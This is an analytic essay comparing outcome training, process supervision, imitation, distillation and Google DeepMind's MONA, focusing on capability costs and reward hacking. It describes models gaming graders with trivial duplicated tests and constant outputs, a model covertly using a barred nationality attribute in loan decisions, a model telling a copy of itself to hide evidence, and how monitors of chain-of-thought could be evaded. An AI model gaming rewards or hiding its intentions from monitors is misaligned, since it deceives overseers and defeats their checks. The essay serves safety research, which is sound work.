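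METR did not test whether outcome training caused the cheating, and it notes that prompts and task wording also affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI does treat training rewards as part of the cause. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes reinforcement learning guidelines that the company published on 29 September 2026. The guidelines recommend removing flawed tasks from the training data and adjusting graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, so that training doesn't reinforce reward hacking.

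Outcome training takes more time and effort than a simple answer check suggests. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that it trains its most capable models without live internet access, monitors them and requires a safety review before each new stage of use, and that these requirements slow its releases. A comparison of test scores leaves out that delay, which Leike would count as a tax on time to deployment. Some of these precautions might also be necessary with step feedback, so the whole delay can't be attributed to answer rewards.

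### Why OpenAI now keeps graders away from the reasoning

OpenAI's safety advice about a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, has changed direction. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues recommended process supervision partly because it directly rewards a chain of thought that people endorse. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, according to The Indian Express, call for automated graders that can't see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning.

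The newer advice follows from developers' use of the reasoning to monitor models. If a model writes that it intends to cheat, a monitor can catch it, and OpenAI describes such a model as easier to monitor than one that leaves the intention out. If a grader penalises any reasoning that mentions cheating, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. The grader rewards both equally, so training may remove the warning while the cheating continues.

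METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the chain of thought for the same reason: it puts less pressure on the model to conceal its intentions. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly. It would be more concerned if future models showed far fewer problems, because they might have learned to evade detection. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR already included attempts to tell another copy of the model to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

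The two pieces of advice concern somewhat different kinds of text. In 2023, the steps were the worked solution, and graders mostly judged whether the math was right. By 2026, developers were also reading long chains of thought for evidence of a model's intentions. Penalizing a model for an algebra mistake puts less pressure on it to hide a plan than penalizing it for describing that plan. But rewarding any part of the reasoning still favours text the grader likes, whether or not that text reflects how the model reached its answer.

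DeepSeek applied some of R1's training rewards to its reasoning as well as its final output. Guo and colleagues judged helpfulness only on the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning, but judged harmlessness on the whole response, including the reasoning. They also applied a language reward directly to the chain of thought. Both the harmlessness judgment and the language reward would conflict with OpenAI's 2026 guidelines.

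The guidelines allow other forms of process supervision. A grader can still penalise an attempt to tamper with a test, because tampering is an action, not a private thought. A supervisor could approve each action before it takes effect, as in MONA, or grade a finished proof without seeing the notes behind it. Using a PRM to choose among finished solutions doesn't retrain the model, so it creates no pressure to hide anything.

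The guidelines do rule out training a model on grades for its own reasoning, which Lightman and colleagues hoped would come next. This changes which method counts as safer. Cheng and colleagues' models scored 2.7 to 5.0 points higher with step scores and a few final answers than with final answers alone. By the 2023 argument, that gain is a negative capability cost. If the same gain appeared in a model with a long chain of thought, a developer who followed the 2026 advice would have to give it up, and it would become a positive cost of keeping the reasoning honest enough to monitor.

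## Imitation and filtered imitation against outcome training

Imitation uses no grades, so it avoids the question of whether to grade a model's reasoning. The loss in capability depends mainly on where the examples come from, since the model learns only what they contain. Models that copy people can fall far behind outcome-trained models on hard tasks. A small model that copies an outcome-trained model can do better than it would by learning from outcomes itself, but someone must first train the teacher on outcomes. A model trained on its own correct answers comes within a few points of full reinforcement learning, but the filter that picks those answers already checks outcomes.

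### Copying people

The widest gap is in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019), which describes AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to predict players' actions in 971,000 recorded games by people in the top 22% of players. It then trained the program further on 16,000 games won by very strong players, so this stage was partly filtered imitation. AlphaStar then ranked above 84% of human players. Next, DeepMind trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. After 44 days, the final version ranked above 99.8% of human players.

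The difference of about 16 percentage points understates the capability cost. On the game's rating scale, the imitation-trained version averaged 3,699 and the final one about 6,050. The game's rating model puts the weaker player's chance of winning at roughly

Φ(−d/568),

where d is the difference in ratings and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a difference of 2,350, the imitation-trained version would win less than one game in 50,000. The formula may be unreliable for such uneven matches, but it shows how a percentile can hide a large cost.

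The imitation-trained version was also much weaker than the best players it copied. The 16,000 winning games came from players rated above 6,200. One likely reason is that a small mistake leads to positions that strong players rarely reach, so their games contain few examples of what to do next.

The final AlphaStar learned from human data as well as from outcomes. Throughout training, Vinyals and colleagues penalised it for moving away from the imitation-trained version, and they sometimes rewarded it for following a human player's strategy. They found this use of human data critical. A program that has learned to fight with ground units does worse when it first tries aircraft, so trial and error would rarely lead it to a good air strategy. The experiment therefore measures what outcome training adds to imitation, not how well outcome training works alone.

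Fewer direct comparisons exist for language models. On grade-school problems, Uesato and colleagues found that a model trained to imitate human solutions scored 4.7 points lower than one trained on outcomes when each had one attempt per problem, but no lower when answers were chosen by a vote among 96 attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* includes scores for a harder comparison. R1-Zero learned only from outcomes. Dev1, the first stage of R1, started from the same base model and was trained to imitate a few thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational, human style. The next stage, Dev2, added outcome training.

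| Test | Imitation (Dev1) | Outcome training (R1-Zero) | Imitation, then outcome training (Dev2) | Capability cost of imitation alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 59.0% | 77.9% | 74.0% | +18.9 points |
| Chinese high-school olympiad | 58.0% | 88.1% | 73.9% | +30.1 points |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 66.1% | 75.8% | 70.7% | +9.7 points |
| MATH-500 | 94.2% | 95.9% | 95.9% | +1.7 points |
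| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.5% | 50.0% | 63.5% | −7.5 points |

The capability cost is large on the contest problems and negative on programming. DeepSeek attributes Dev1's weaker reasoning to the small number of examples, so more examples might have reduced the cost. Even so, imitation accounts for much of the progress on the AIME, where the base model scored 15.6%. The examples probably weren't purely human, because DeepSeek says it used reasoning from R1-Zero to train other models.

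Dev2 scored lower than R1-Zero on both contests, although it had both kinds of training. This fits DeepSeek's suspicion that starting with imitation can keep a model from finding better ways to reason. But the two runs also differed in other ways, including Dev2's reward for keeping to one language.

Finished human solutions seem to be poor training examples for reasoning models. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that training directly on them "offers no benefit" for hard math problems, because models often can't imitate proofs that are too unlike their own reasoning. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025), models trained on human-written solutions to 50 problems had much lower single-attempt accuracy than models trained on solutions by a language model that does no extended reasoning. With a majority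 vote among 64 attempts, the two groups did about equally well.

The paper suggests that people usually write a solution after working it out informally, and often put the conclusion before the steps that support it. DeepSeek similarly notes that human solutions often leave out the checking and rethinking. Some of the capability lost by imitating people may therefore be due to these omissions. A record of a mathematician's scratch work, including false starts, might be a better example to copy than the finished proof.

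The ByteDance researchers found a way to use human solutions indirectly. Before reinforcement learning begins, they show the model part of a solution, let it work through the problem in its own words, and train it on the successful attempts. The model can then solve more of the hard problems, so reinforcement learning has more successes to reward.

### Copying a model that learned from outcomes

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. DeepSeek compared it with direct outcome training on Qwen2.5-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model. One copy learned to imitate R1's solutions and had no reinforcement learning of its own, while another went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on math, programming and science problems. The table also gives the scores of Dev2, the teacher for the reasoning examples.

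| Test | Distilled 32B model | Outcome-trained 32B model | Teacher (Dev2) | Capability cost of distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 72.6% | 47.0% | 74.0% | −25.6 points |
| MATH-500 | 94.3% | 91.6% | 95.9% | −2.7 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 62.1% | 55.0% | 70.7% | −7.1 points |
| LiveCodeBench | 57.2% | 40.2% | 63.5% | −17.0 points |

Imitation scored higher than outcome training on all four tests. But DeepSeek took the imitated solutions from a model that had already learned from outcomes, and kept only the correct ones. This gave about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which it added 200,000 on other tasks. The model trained on these examples still scored lower than its teacher on every test. The comparison is between outcome training on a 32-billion-parameter model and outcome training on a 671-billion-parameter model whose solutions a smaller model then imitated.

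Model size matters because reinforcement learning needs some successes to build on. In DeepSeek's early attempts, reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve the AIME scores of models with 7 and 16 billion parameters. These models tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. A later attempt with another 7-billion-parameter model reached 22.3%. A distilled model of that size scored 55.5%, though it started from a newer base model.

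Distillation takes little compute only if the developer doesn't have to train the teacher. Suppose that training the teacher takes 100 units of compute, distilling it into a small model takes 1, and training a small model directly on outcomes takes 20. One small model would then take 101 units with distillation and 20 with direct training. Six small models, the number DeepSeek released, would take 106 units with distillation and 120 with direct training. A developer who downloads someone else's teacher would use 1 unit per model.

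Training the student model can take very few resources. The s1 project (2025) used 1,000 examples from a stronger model, about one for every 800 in DeepSeek's dataset. Using so few examples reduces the resources needed to train the student, but not those needed to produce a model worth imitating.

The capability cost could change sign if the teacher were not outcome-trained. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model as R1 but is not a reasoning model, scored 39.2% on the AIME. A 32B student that matched V3 would have scored 7.8 points below the outcome-trained 32B model. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond human intelligence may still require larger-scale reinforcement learning.

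The usual safety argument for imitation is that the model stays close to behaviour people understand. Distillation also weakens this argument, because the student stays close to its teacher instead. If the teacher has learned to reach right answers through bad reasoning, a filter that checks only answers will let that reasoning through, and the student will learn it too.

### Copying its own right answers

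Filtered imitation needs no teacher. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared filtered imitation with GRPO on math problems. In each round of RAFT, the basic version, the model writes four solutions to each of 1,024 problems and trains on the correct ones. RAFT++ adds two techniques from reinforcement learning. It reweights each solution to account for how the model has changed since writing it, and it limits how much one update can change the model.

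The researchers tuned every method separately and averaged accuracy over three math tests, with 16 attempts at each problem:

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Reinforce | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT scored 4.0 points lower than GRPO with the Qwen model and 2.5 points lower with the Llama model. RAFT++ scored only 0.2 and 0.8 points lower. Like GRPO, Reinforce, the simplest reinforcement learning method in the table, trains the model away from wrong answers, yet it did worse than RAFT++ with both models. Xiong and colleagues suspect that a wrong final answer is too crude a signal, because a failed solution may contain many good steps.

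RAFT and GRPO also give different weight to easy and hard problems. Suppose a model gets one of four solutions right on a hard problem and three of four right on an easy one. RAFT trains on one solution to the hard problem and three to the easy one, so the easy problem has three times as much influence. GRPO gives the one right solution to the hard problem an advantage of +1.73 and each of the three right solutions to the easy problem +0.58, so the total push towards right answers is the same for both problems. If all four solutions to a problem are right, GRPO does not train on it, while RAFT still does.

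This difference may help explain why RAFT++, which learned faster than GRPO at first, slowed down at around the hundredth iteration and finally fell behind. Xiong and colleagues trace the slowdown to a rapid fall in entropy, which measures how varied the model's choices of next word are. A model that writes nearly the same solution every time has little chance of finding a better one. When they loosened the limit on making unlikely words more likely, the Llama model's outputs stayed more varied and RAFT++ did better late in training.

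Wrong answers seem to help GRPO mainly by slowing this loss of variety. They can also do harm, since Reinforce's training reward rose considerably when Xiong and colleagues removed every problem on which all the model's attempts had failed. GRPO already ignores these problems, and the researchers think this explains most of its advantage over Reinforce.

The small capability loss from RAFT++ is weak evidence for imitation as a safety measure, because its filter checks outcomes. The model also learns to copy any faulty reasoning or cheating that passes the filter. Filtered imitation doesn't necessarily keep a model closer to its original behaviour, since RAFT++ moved away from the starting model faster than GRPO did early in training.

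A developer could filter by approval of the reasoning instead. In Uesato and colleagues' study, results were only 0.2 points worse when filtering with a process reward model (PRM) than with an outcome reward model (ORM), but the gap could be larger on harder tasks.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones

If outcome training mainly teaches a model to repeat what already worked, filtered imitation should be able to do nearly as well. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested that idea by giving models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. To reduce the effect of chance, they generate n attempts, count the c correct ones and calculate

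pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If 3 of 10 attempts are right, pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 53%.

Training can raise a model's single-attempt accuracy while reducing the number of problems it can solve at all. For example, on a hypothetical test of 100 problems, a model might start with a 5% chance of solving each of 80 problems and no chance on the other 20. After training, it might have a 50% chance on each of 60 problems and no chance on the other 40.

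| Attempts per problem | Solved before training | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 30.0% |
| 8 | 26.9% | 59.8% |
| 32 | 64.5% | 60.0% |
| 256 | 80.0% | 60.0% |

The curves cross at 28 attempts. After training, the model was far more reliable on 60 problems but could no longer solve 20 that it had occasionally solved before.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several families of models and on math, programming and visual reasoning tests. For example, an untrained 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems in one math benchmark than its outcome-trained version when each had 128 attempts. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH, then tested it on 821 others and on MATH500:

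| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

By step 450, training had nearly tripled single-attempt accuracy on Omni-MATH, but the model solved about 43 fewer problems within 256 attempts.

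Lucky guesses could produce this pattern, since a model with many attempts may reach a right answer through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the outcome-trained model for 23 of 25. The curves also crossed on programming problems, where the tests are hard to pass by guessing.

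They concluded that the base models could already produce the outcome-trained models' reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, one base model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once. Its outcome-trained version solved 19 of those 23 problems and no others. The trained model's solutions also had low perplexity under the base model, meaning that the base model assigned them high probabilities.

The perplexity evidence is weaker than it looks because it comes from only two AIME problems, with 16 solutions each from the base model and the trained one. Perplexity also averages over all the tokens in a solution, so it can stay low even when the solution contains one decisive step that the base model would almost never take. If a single token in a 1,000-token solution had a probability of one in a million instead of nearly one, perplexity would rise by only about 1.4%.

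The loss of solvable problems also depends on how long training lasts. At step 150, the GRPO-trained model solved slightly more of MATH500 within 256 attempts than the base model did. Yue and colleagues tested five other reinforcement learning algorithms, and all beat the base model on this measure, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. On Omni-MATH, three of the six algorithms matched the base model or did slightly better. A short period of outcome training therefore made the model much more reliable with almost no loss of solvable problems.

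The later decline may be partly due to repetition. At 128 problems per step, the model goes through the 2,000 training problems about 29 times in 450 steps. Between steps 150 and 450, single-attempt accuracy rose by 16.4 points on those problems but by only 3.2 points on the test problems, which suggests the model was increasingly learning the training set.

By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 solved clearly more problems than its base model at every number of attempts that Yue and colleagues plotted. They take this as evidence that a student can learn new ways of reasoning from a stronger teacher. The result doesn't show whether the teacher got them from its own outcome training or from its pretraining as a much larger model.

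Yue and colleagues offer an explanation for why outcome training discovers new strategies in Go but not, so far, in language models. A language model has vastly more possible outputs than a Go program has moves, so it relies on its pretraining to produce anything sensible. Attempts that stray far from pretraining are usually nonsense and get no reward, so training strengthens what the model already does. They suggest better exploration, larger-scale training and tasks with many rounds of feedback as ways past this limit.

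ProRL, a 2025 paper from Nvidia, replied that outcome training can add abilities if it runs for much longer and covers more varied tasks. It reported that the trained model solved problems the starting model had failed in every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that outcome training with a curriculum can take a model beyond its base. Setlur and colleagues' earlier experiment points the same way, since their progress rewards produced a model that solved problems its predecessor had failed 256 times.

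Both sides could be right, because a limit that holds in a short training run may not hold in a longer one. Yue and colleagues' 450-step run used about 460,000 solutions, while R1-Zero's 10,400 steps used about 5.3 million and started from a far larger model.

Even if outcome training adds no abilities, it makes a model more reliable, which matters to anyone who can't check the answers. The base model in the Omni-MATH experiment found a right answer to 69.1% of the problems within 256 attempts, but to only 10.2% on the first attempt. A developer with a reliable checker, such as a good set of software tests, could draw many attempts from the base model and lose little except computing power. In the made-up example, the untrained model needs ten attempts to match the trained model's 30%, which is a 900% tax when measured, as Leike does, in extra computing power.

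The dispute also affects whether Xiong and colleagues' near-tie would hold over longer training. If outcome training only makes existing abilities more reliable, there are few other gains for RAFT++ to miss, and the capability gap should stay small. If longer training adds abilities, the gap should grow as training continues, because filtered imitation loses variety sooner and stops exploring.

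## Myopic training on coding and loan decisions

Imitation limits a model to what its examples contain. MONA, the Google DeepMind method, uses reinforcement learning, so the model can find its own steps, but it trains each step only on that step's own reward. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning on two language-model tasks, writing code and deciding loan applications, in which a model can raise its score by cheating over two steps. MONA scored lower in both tasks on the reward used in training, but its code did better on hidden tests, and its loan decisions were about as good as they could be without using the applicant's nationality, which the designers had barred. The experiments don't show how MONA compares with ordinary reinforcement learning on a reward that is hard to cheat.

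### The same rewards with a shorter reach

A policy π is the rule by which a model chooses its next action. In situation sᵢ, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy

π(sᵢ) = argmax_π { r(sᵢ, π(sᵢ)) + E[ Σ γʲ⁻ⁱ r(sⱼ, π(sⱼ)) ] }, summed over all later steps j.

The first term is the reward for the current step, and the second is the average total of all later rewards, weighted by γ. MONA replaces the second term with the overseer's approval:

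π(sᵢ) = argmax_π { rᴵ(sᵢ, π(sᵢ)) + rᴬ(sᵢ, π(sᵢ)) }.

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, the overseer's advance estimate of the action's later usefulness.

In the coding and loan tasks, each step gets a single score that serves as both terms. If the two scores are r₁ and r₂, ordinary training credits the first step with r₁ + γr₂, while MONA credits it with r₁ alone. Both methods train the second step on r₂. To implement MONA, Farquhar and colleagues let the model complete whole episodes, split each one into one-step episodes and ran the usual training update. Both methods used the same scoring rules.

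### Code graded by the model's own tests

The coding task simulates a situation where a developer can't reliably check whether a program is correct and depends on the model for part of the evaluation. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 Google model, receives a short programming problem, such as deciding whether a triangle is isosceles, and writes ten tests for it. It then receives the problem again with its tests and writes the code.

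A frozen copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash grades the tests. A test earns 1 point if its input is valid and its expected output is correct, 0.3 if only one of these holds, and 0 otherwise. The grader's instructions do not include checking whether the tests cover the whole problem. The code's score is the share of the model's own tests that it passes, minus 0.002 per character.

The test-writing score has only a tenth of the weight of the code score. In a made-up example, one set of tests is thorough and gets a quality score of 1, but the model's code passes only eight of the ten. Another set is trivial and gets 0.9, and the code passes all ten. With γ at 1 and the length penalty left out, the credit for writing the tests is:

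| Tests | Weighted test score | Code score | Credit under ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Trivial | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 0.09 |

MONA favours the thorough tests over the trivial ones, and ordinary training does the reverse. With these weights, passing one more test out of ten adds as much reward in ordinary training as replacing worthless tests with perfect ones.

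Farquhar and colleagues used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. They started with a public collection of basic Python problems, many of which were ambiguous or had incorrect tests. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger model, to rewrite the problems, add new ones and produce 10 to 20 hidden tests for each. To remove ambiguous problems, they generated 20 solutions per problem and grouped them by which tests they passed. They kept a problem only if the largest group had at least 10 more solutions than the next largest. The hidden tests were therefore also largely model-generated, but neither training method could influence them.

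Gemini 1.5 Flash had already been trained on so many similar problems that further training would have taught it little. The researchers therefore told it in the prompt that it was a "bad programmer" who should write an incorrect solution. This gave both methods a weak starting point.

### From narrow tests to constant answers

At the start of training, the model made obvious mistakes, such as writing code that returned the larger of two numbers when the problem asked for the smaller. After 300 to 400 training updates, both versions wrote much better code, but the ordinary version's tests already covered a narrower range of inputs. For a problem that asked for code to capitalise the first and last letter of every word in a string, the ordinary version tested only single words and an empty string. The MONA version also tested whole sentences, single letters and a string containing only a space.

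After about 500 updates, ordinary training had produced blatant reward hacking. For a problem about sorting a list, the model wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. Later it settled on repeating one test and returning a constant. The model trained with MONA kept improving and solved the sorting problem with Python's built-in sorting function.

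In the sorting example, a very small extra reward was enough to cause this behaviour. Correct code would also have passed the ten identical tests, but returning "A" instead of "sorted(A)" saves eight characters, which reduces the length penalty by 0.016. Farquhar and colleagues think the length penalty probably made the hacking especially strong.

The researchers trained ten copies of the model with each method, using different random seeds. Ordinary training reached a higher observed reward than MONA, so MONA's capability cost is positive on that measure. MONA did better on the hidden tests, so its cost there is negative. The researchers plotted these results as curves without stating the final scores, so the signs of the costs are clearer than their sizes.

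The negative cost does not necessarily mean that MONA taught the model new skills. Without the "bad programmer" prompt, the MONA model learned nothing new, and its advantage came from avoiding the reward hacking that still damaged the ordinarily trained model. With the prompt, MONA may have improved the model partly by recovering skills that the prompt had suppressed.

The size of the advantage also depends on when training stops. At 300 to 400 updates, ordinary training had improved the code without yet causing consistent cheating. A developer with some reliable tests could have kept that version, but the developer in this scenario has none.

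### Why MONA did not favour trivial tests

Ten copies of a correct, trivial test should get full marks from a grader that checks only validity and correctness. They might even be safer than thorough tests, since a complicated test is easier to get wrong. In the capitalisation problem, for example, the MONA version gave the wrong expected output for a five-word sentence. Myopic training on a strict correctness score could therefore also favour simple tests.

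Filan (2025), host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, raised a similar objection with David Lindner, one of the MONA researchers. Lindner replied that a strict correctness score would not push the model towards trivial tests, so it would probably keep writing the kinds of tests it wrote before training. But he thought the main explanation was that the grader gave somewhat higher scores to more complete tests, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone.

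Lindner considers this kind of grader realistic. A person who can't fully judge a set of tests may still find it strange that the same test appears ten times. With MONA, the overseer only has to prefer the good plan slightly, because no later reward can outweigh that preference.

Both methods used the same grader, so its preferences can't explain why only ordinary training led to trivial tests. But they do affect how well MONA performed. With a stricter or less perceptive grader, MONA might have produced weaker tests and therefore weaker code, since the tests supply the reward for the code.

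In the coding step, the model can also cheat by writing a separate rule for each test input that returns the expected output, without solving the problem. MONA does not address this kind of cheating. Lindner told Filan that it sometimes happened, more often with ordinary training than with MONA. The length penalty discourages it because a list of special cases takes many characters. MONA's good score on the hidden tests therefore depends partly on the length penalty, which is unrelated to the training horizon.

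### Loan decisions without nationality

Farquhar and colleagues invented all the data in the loan task, so the performance lost by following the designers' rule can be calculated exactly. Each applicant wants to borrow $5,000, and the application lists their age, gender, income, expenses, education, occupation and nationality.

To create the correct decisions, the researchers marked each application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then reversed a random 30% of these decisions. They assigned nationality based on the final decisions, making every accepted applicant Welsh and every rejected applicant English. Cash flow therefore predicts the correct decision 70% of the time, while nationality predicts it every time.

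The model first summarizes the relevant facts in a loan application. A frozen copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash checks the summary for references to nationality and can subtract up to 1 point. The model then sees only its summary and accepts or rejects the application, receiving +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one.

If the model ignores nationality, the best it can do is follow cash flow, for an average reward of

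0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

The remaining 30% of decisions are random reversals that no other fact in the application predicts. A more skilled model therefore can't raise this limit, but one that uses nationality can earn 1.0.

Over five runs with each method, MONA scored close to 0.4, while ordinary training scored well above that. The monitor almost never penalised either version. To test whether nationality explained the gap, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, leaving the correct decision the same. The ordinary version's reward fell sharply, showing that it had used the barred attribute, while the MONA version's reward barely changed.

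On observed reward, MONA has a capability cost of up to 0.6. This is the value of the information that the designers had ruled out, and a human loan officer who followed the same rule would also lose it. The sign would change if the link between nationality and repayment disappeared. The table gives the expected scores of two ideal decision rules, one that uses only nationality and one that uses only cash flow:

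| Applications | Uses nationality | Uses cash flow | Cost of ignoring nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 1.0 | 0.4 | +0.6 |
| Nationality assigned at random | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Nationality always swapped | −1.0 | 0.4 | −1.4 |

Removing nationality from the applications before training would give a better estimate of how much myopic training reduces performance. No method could then score above 0.4 on average, and MONA already comes close to that, so the short horizon itself seems to cause almost no loss of performance in this task.

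### Why the short horizon cost so little

MONA gave the model almost no useful feedback on its summaries. The monitor penalised references to nationality, but the model rarely made any. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the results were much the same.

Most of the MONA version's improvement seems to have come from learning to make decisions. An untrained copy of Gemini earned about half as much reward when given the MONA version's summaries. If the MONA version earned 0.4, for example, the untrained copy would have earned about 0.2, meaning that about 60% of its decisions were correct instead of 70%.

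Filan asked how the model could write useful summaries when nothing rewarded it for including the right facts. Lindner explained that the applications were short, with perhaps five to ten relevant facts. The team had not limited the length of the summaries, so the model could repeat everything that seemed relevant. He expected MONA to lose some performance if the applications were long and the summaries had to be short.

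That harder version would be a better test of capability cost. With ordinary training, the model could learn from the loan decisions which facts to keep, whereas with MONA it would depend on its initial habits or the overseer's judgment. Lindner suggested adding a grader that checks whether a summary contains the information needed for a decision. The capability cost would then depend on how well the grader identified that information.

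The coding task also gives the model little reason to plan ahead honestly. The model sees the full problem again before writing the code, so it can write a correct program even if its tests are poor. Under ordinary training, it can gain a lot by making the tests easier but may gain little by making them more helpful.

Both tasks have only two steps, so MONA only stops the first step from learning from the second step's reward. The second step, which produces the final answer, still learns from the final reward. In a 50-step task, 49 steps would lose that feedback. Farquhar and colleagues studied longer sequences in a gridworld, a simple simulated environment, but without a language model.

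### The missing comparison with a sound reward

Farquhar and colleagues trained models with MONA and with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same flawed reward, which is the right comparison for finding out whether a shorter horizon prevents multi-step reward hacking. They did not train a model with ordinary reinforcement learning on the hidden coding tests, so the comparison can't show how much capability a developer with a good measure of results would lose by using MONA.

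Suppose that ordinary training on the flawed reward produces code that passes 35% of the hidden tests, and MONA's code passes 60%. These numbers are invented, as are two possible results for ordinary training on a sound reward:

| Ordinary training used for comparison | Its hidden-test score | MONA's score | Capability cost of MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed reward | 35% | 60% | −25 points |
| Sound reward, if it helps a little | 55% | 60% | −5 points |
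| Sound reward, if it helps a lot | 75% | 60% | +15 points |

The published experiment covers only the top row. Its result is consistent with either of the other rows, so it is unknown whether MONA produces a more or less capable model than training on a sound outcome reward.

Each problem in the dataset came with 10 to 20 hidden tests, so the researchers could have made this comparison by using some of the tests to reward the code during training and keeping the others for evaluation. Running MONA with the same improved code reward would also have shown how much of any difference came from the horizon and how much from the reward.

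Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA for situations in which no sound reward exists. A developer there can't use outcome training with a sound reward, which the paper doesn't test, so the relevant comparison is with outcome training on a flawed reward. Lindner told Filan that the team saw a trade-off between safety and performance only when they measured performance by observed reward. He did not claim that MONA could match everything outcome training might achieve with a well-specified reward.

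The developer could instead improve the flawed reward, for example by having the grader check whether the tests cover the problem or having a program reject duplicate tests. Farquhar and colleagues recommended that developers of current systems try more monitoring and detection of reward hacking before using MONA. They did not report how ordinary training performed with these fixes in the coding task. If a simple fix prevented the hacking, MONA's advantage on the hidden tests could shrink or disappear. Farquhar and colleagues worry that people will not notice reward hacking in future systems and so will not know what to fix.

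A follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), reproduced the gridworld experiment and did not repeat the language-model tasks.

### Are the tasks realistic enough?

The researchers call their tasks "model organisms", meaning simplified cases that bring out a particular problem for study. Lindner agreed in the interview with Filan that nobody would try to build a better coding agent this way. The team had hoped to demonstrate MONA in much more realistic settings and started with more complex versions of the coding task, but the models of the time explored too few sensible strategies for reinforcement learning to work well. By June 2025, Lindner expected such experiments to be much easier, and he thought measuring the trade-off between safety and performance required a realistic setting.

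The researchers argue that the tasks are realistic in the ways that matter for reward hacking. They intend the coding task to represent work such as large software projects or scientific research, where a developer may need the model's help to define success. They also say their nationality monitor is close to what a reasonable developer would use. The models had no private scratchpad for planning their cheating, so the experiments did not depend on hiding their reasoning from the overseer.

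These are good reasons to take the hacking seriously, and they are stronger now that METR has found cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol, a far more capable model. Tasks that reward cheating look less artificial than they did when the MONA paper appeared. But even if the cheating is realistic, the measured capability cost may not be representative. That also depends on how often ordinary work rewards cheating and how much honest long-term planning a myopic method gives up.

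Ordinary reinforcement learning did not always lead to hacking. In an auction task that Farquhar and colleagues left out of their main results, two agents bid against each other over several rounds. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, which would have earned them more. The agents tried various ways of coordinating but eventually went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. The researchers suspect that the long episodes and the separate updates for each agent made training too difficult.

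In early versions of the coding task, the researchers also reported that the model rarely tried to reward hack, so both methods learned acceptable behaviour. They revised the task until reward hacking appeared. That was reasonable for testing whether MONA prevents hacking, but it means the published comparison comes from a setting in which ordinary training was likely to fail. The early versions could have provided a fairer estimate of capability cost, because neither method was losing performance to cheating, but the researchers did not report the hidden-test scores from those runs.

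## How planning horizon and approval quality set the cost

The coding and loan tasks have only two steps, so they can't be used to study horizons between one step and the whole task. Farquhar and colleagues studied these intermediate horizons in Camera Dropbox, a simulated puzzle that can last 50 steps. When approval was accurate, an agent with a one-step horizon did the task as intended, so the short horizon didn't reduce performance by the designers' own measure. When approval was poor, the agent needed a longer horizon to finish the task reliably, and with a long enough horizon it learned to cheat. The performance lost under MONA therefore depends heavily on how well the overseer can tell which steps will be useful later.

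### A puzzle with a camera

The agent moves around a 4×4 grid with two boxes and a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera points along the bottom row towards the hole. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects that. But if the agent first blocks the camera's view with one box, it can push the other into the hole without ending the episode, then push in the first box to score again.

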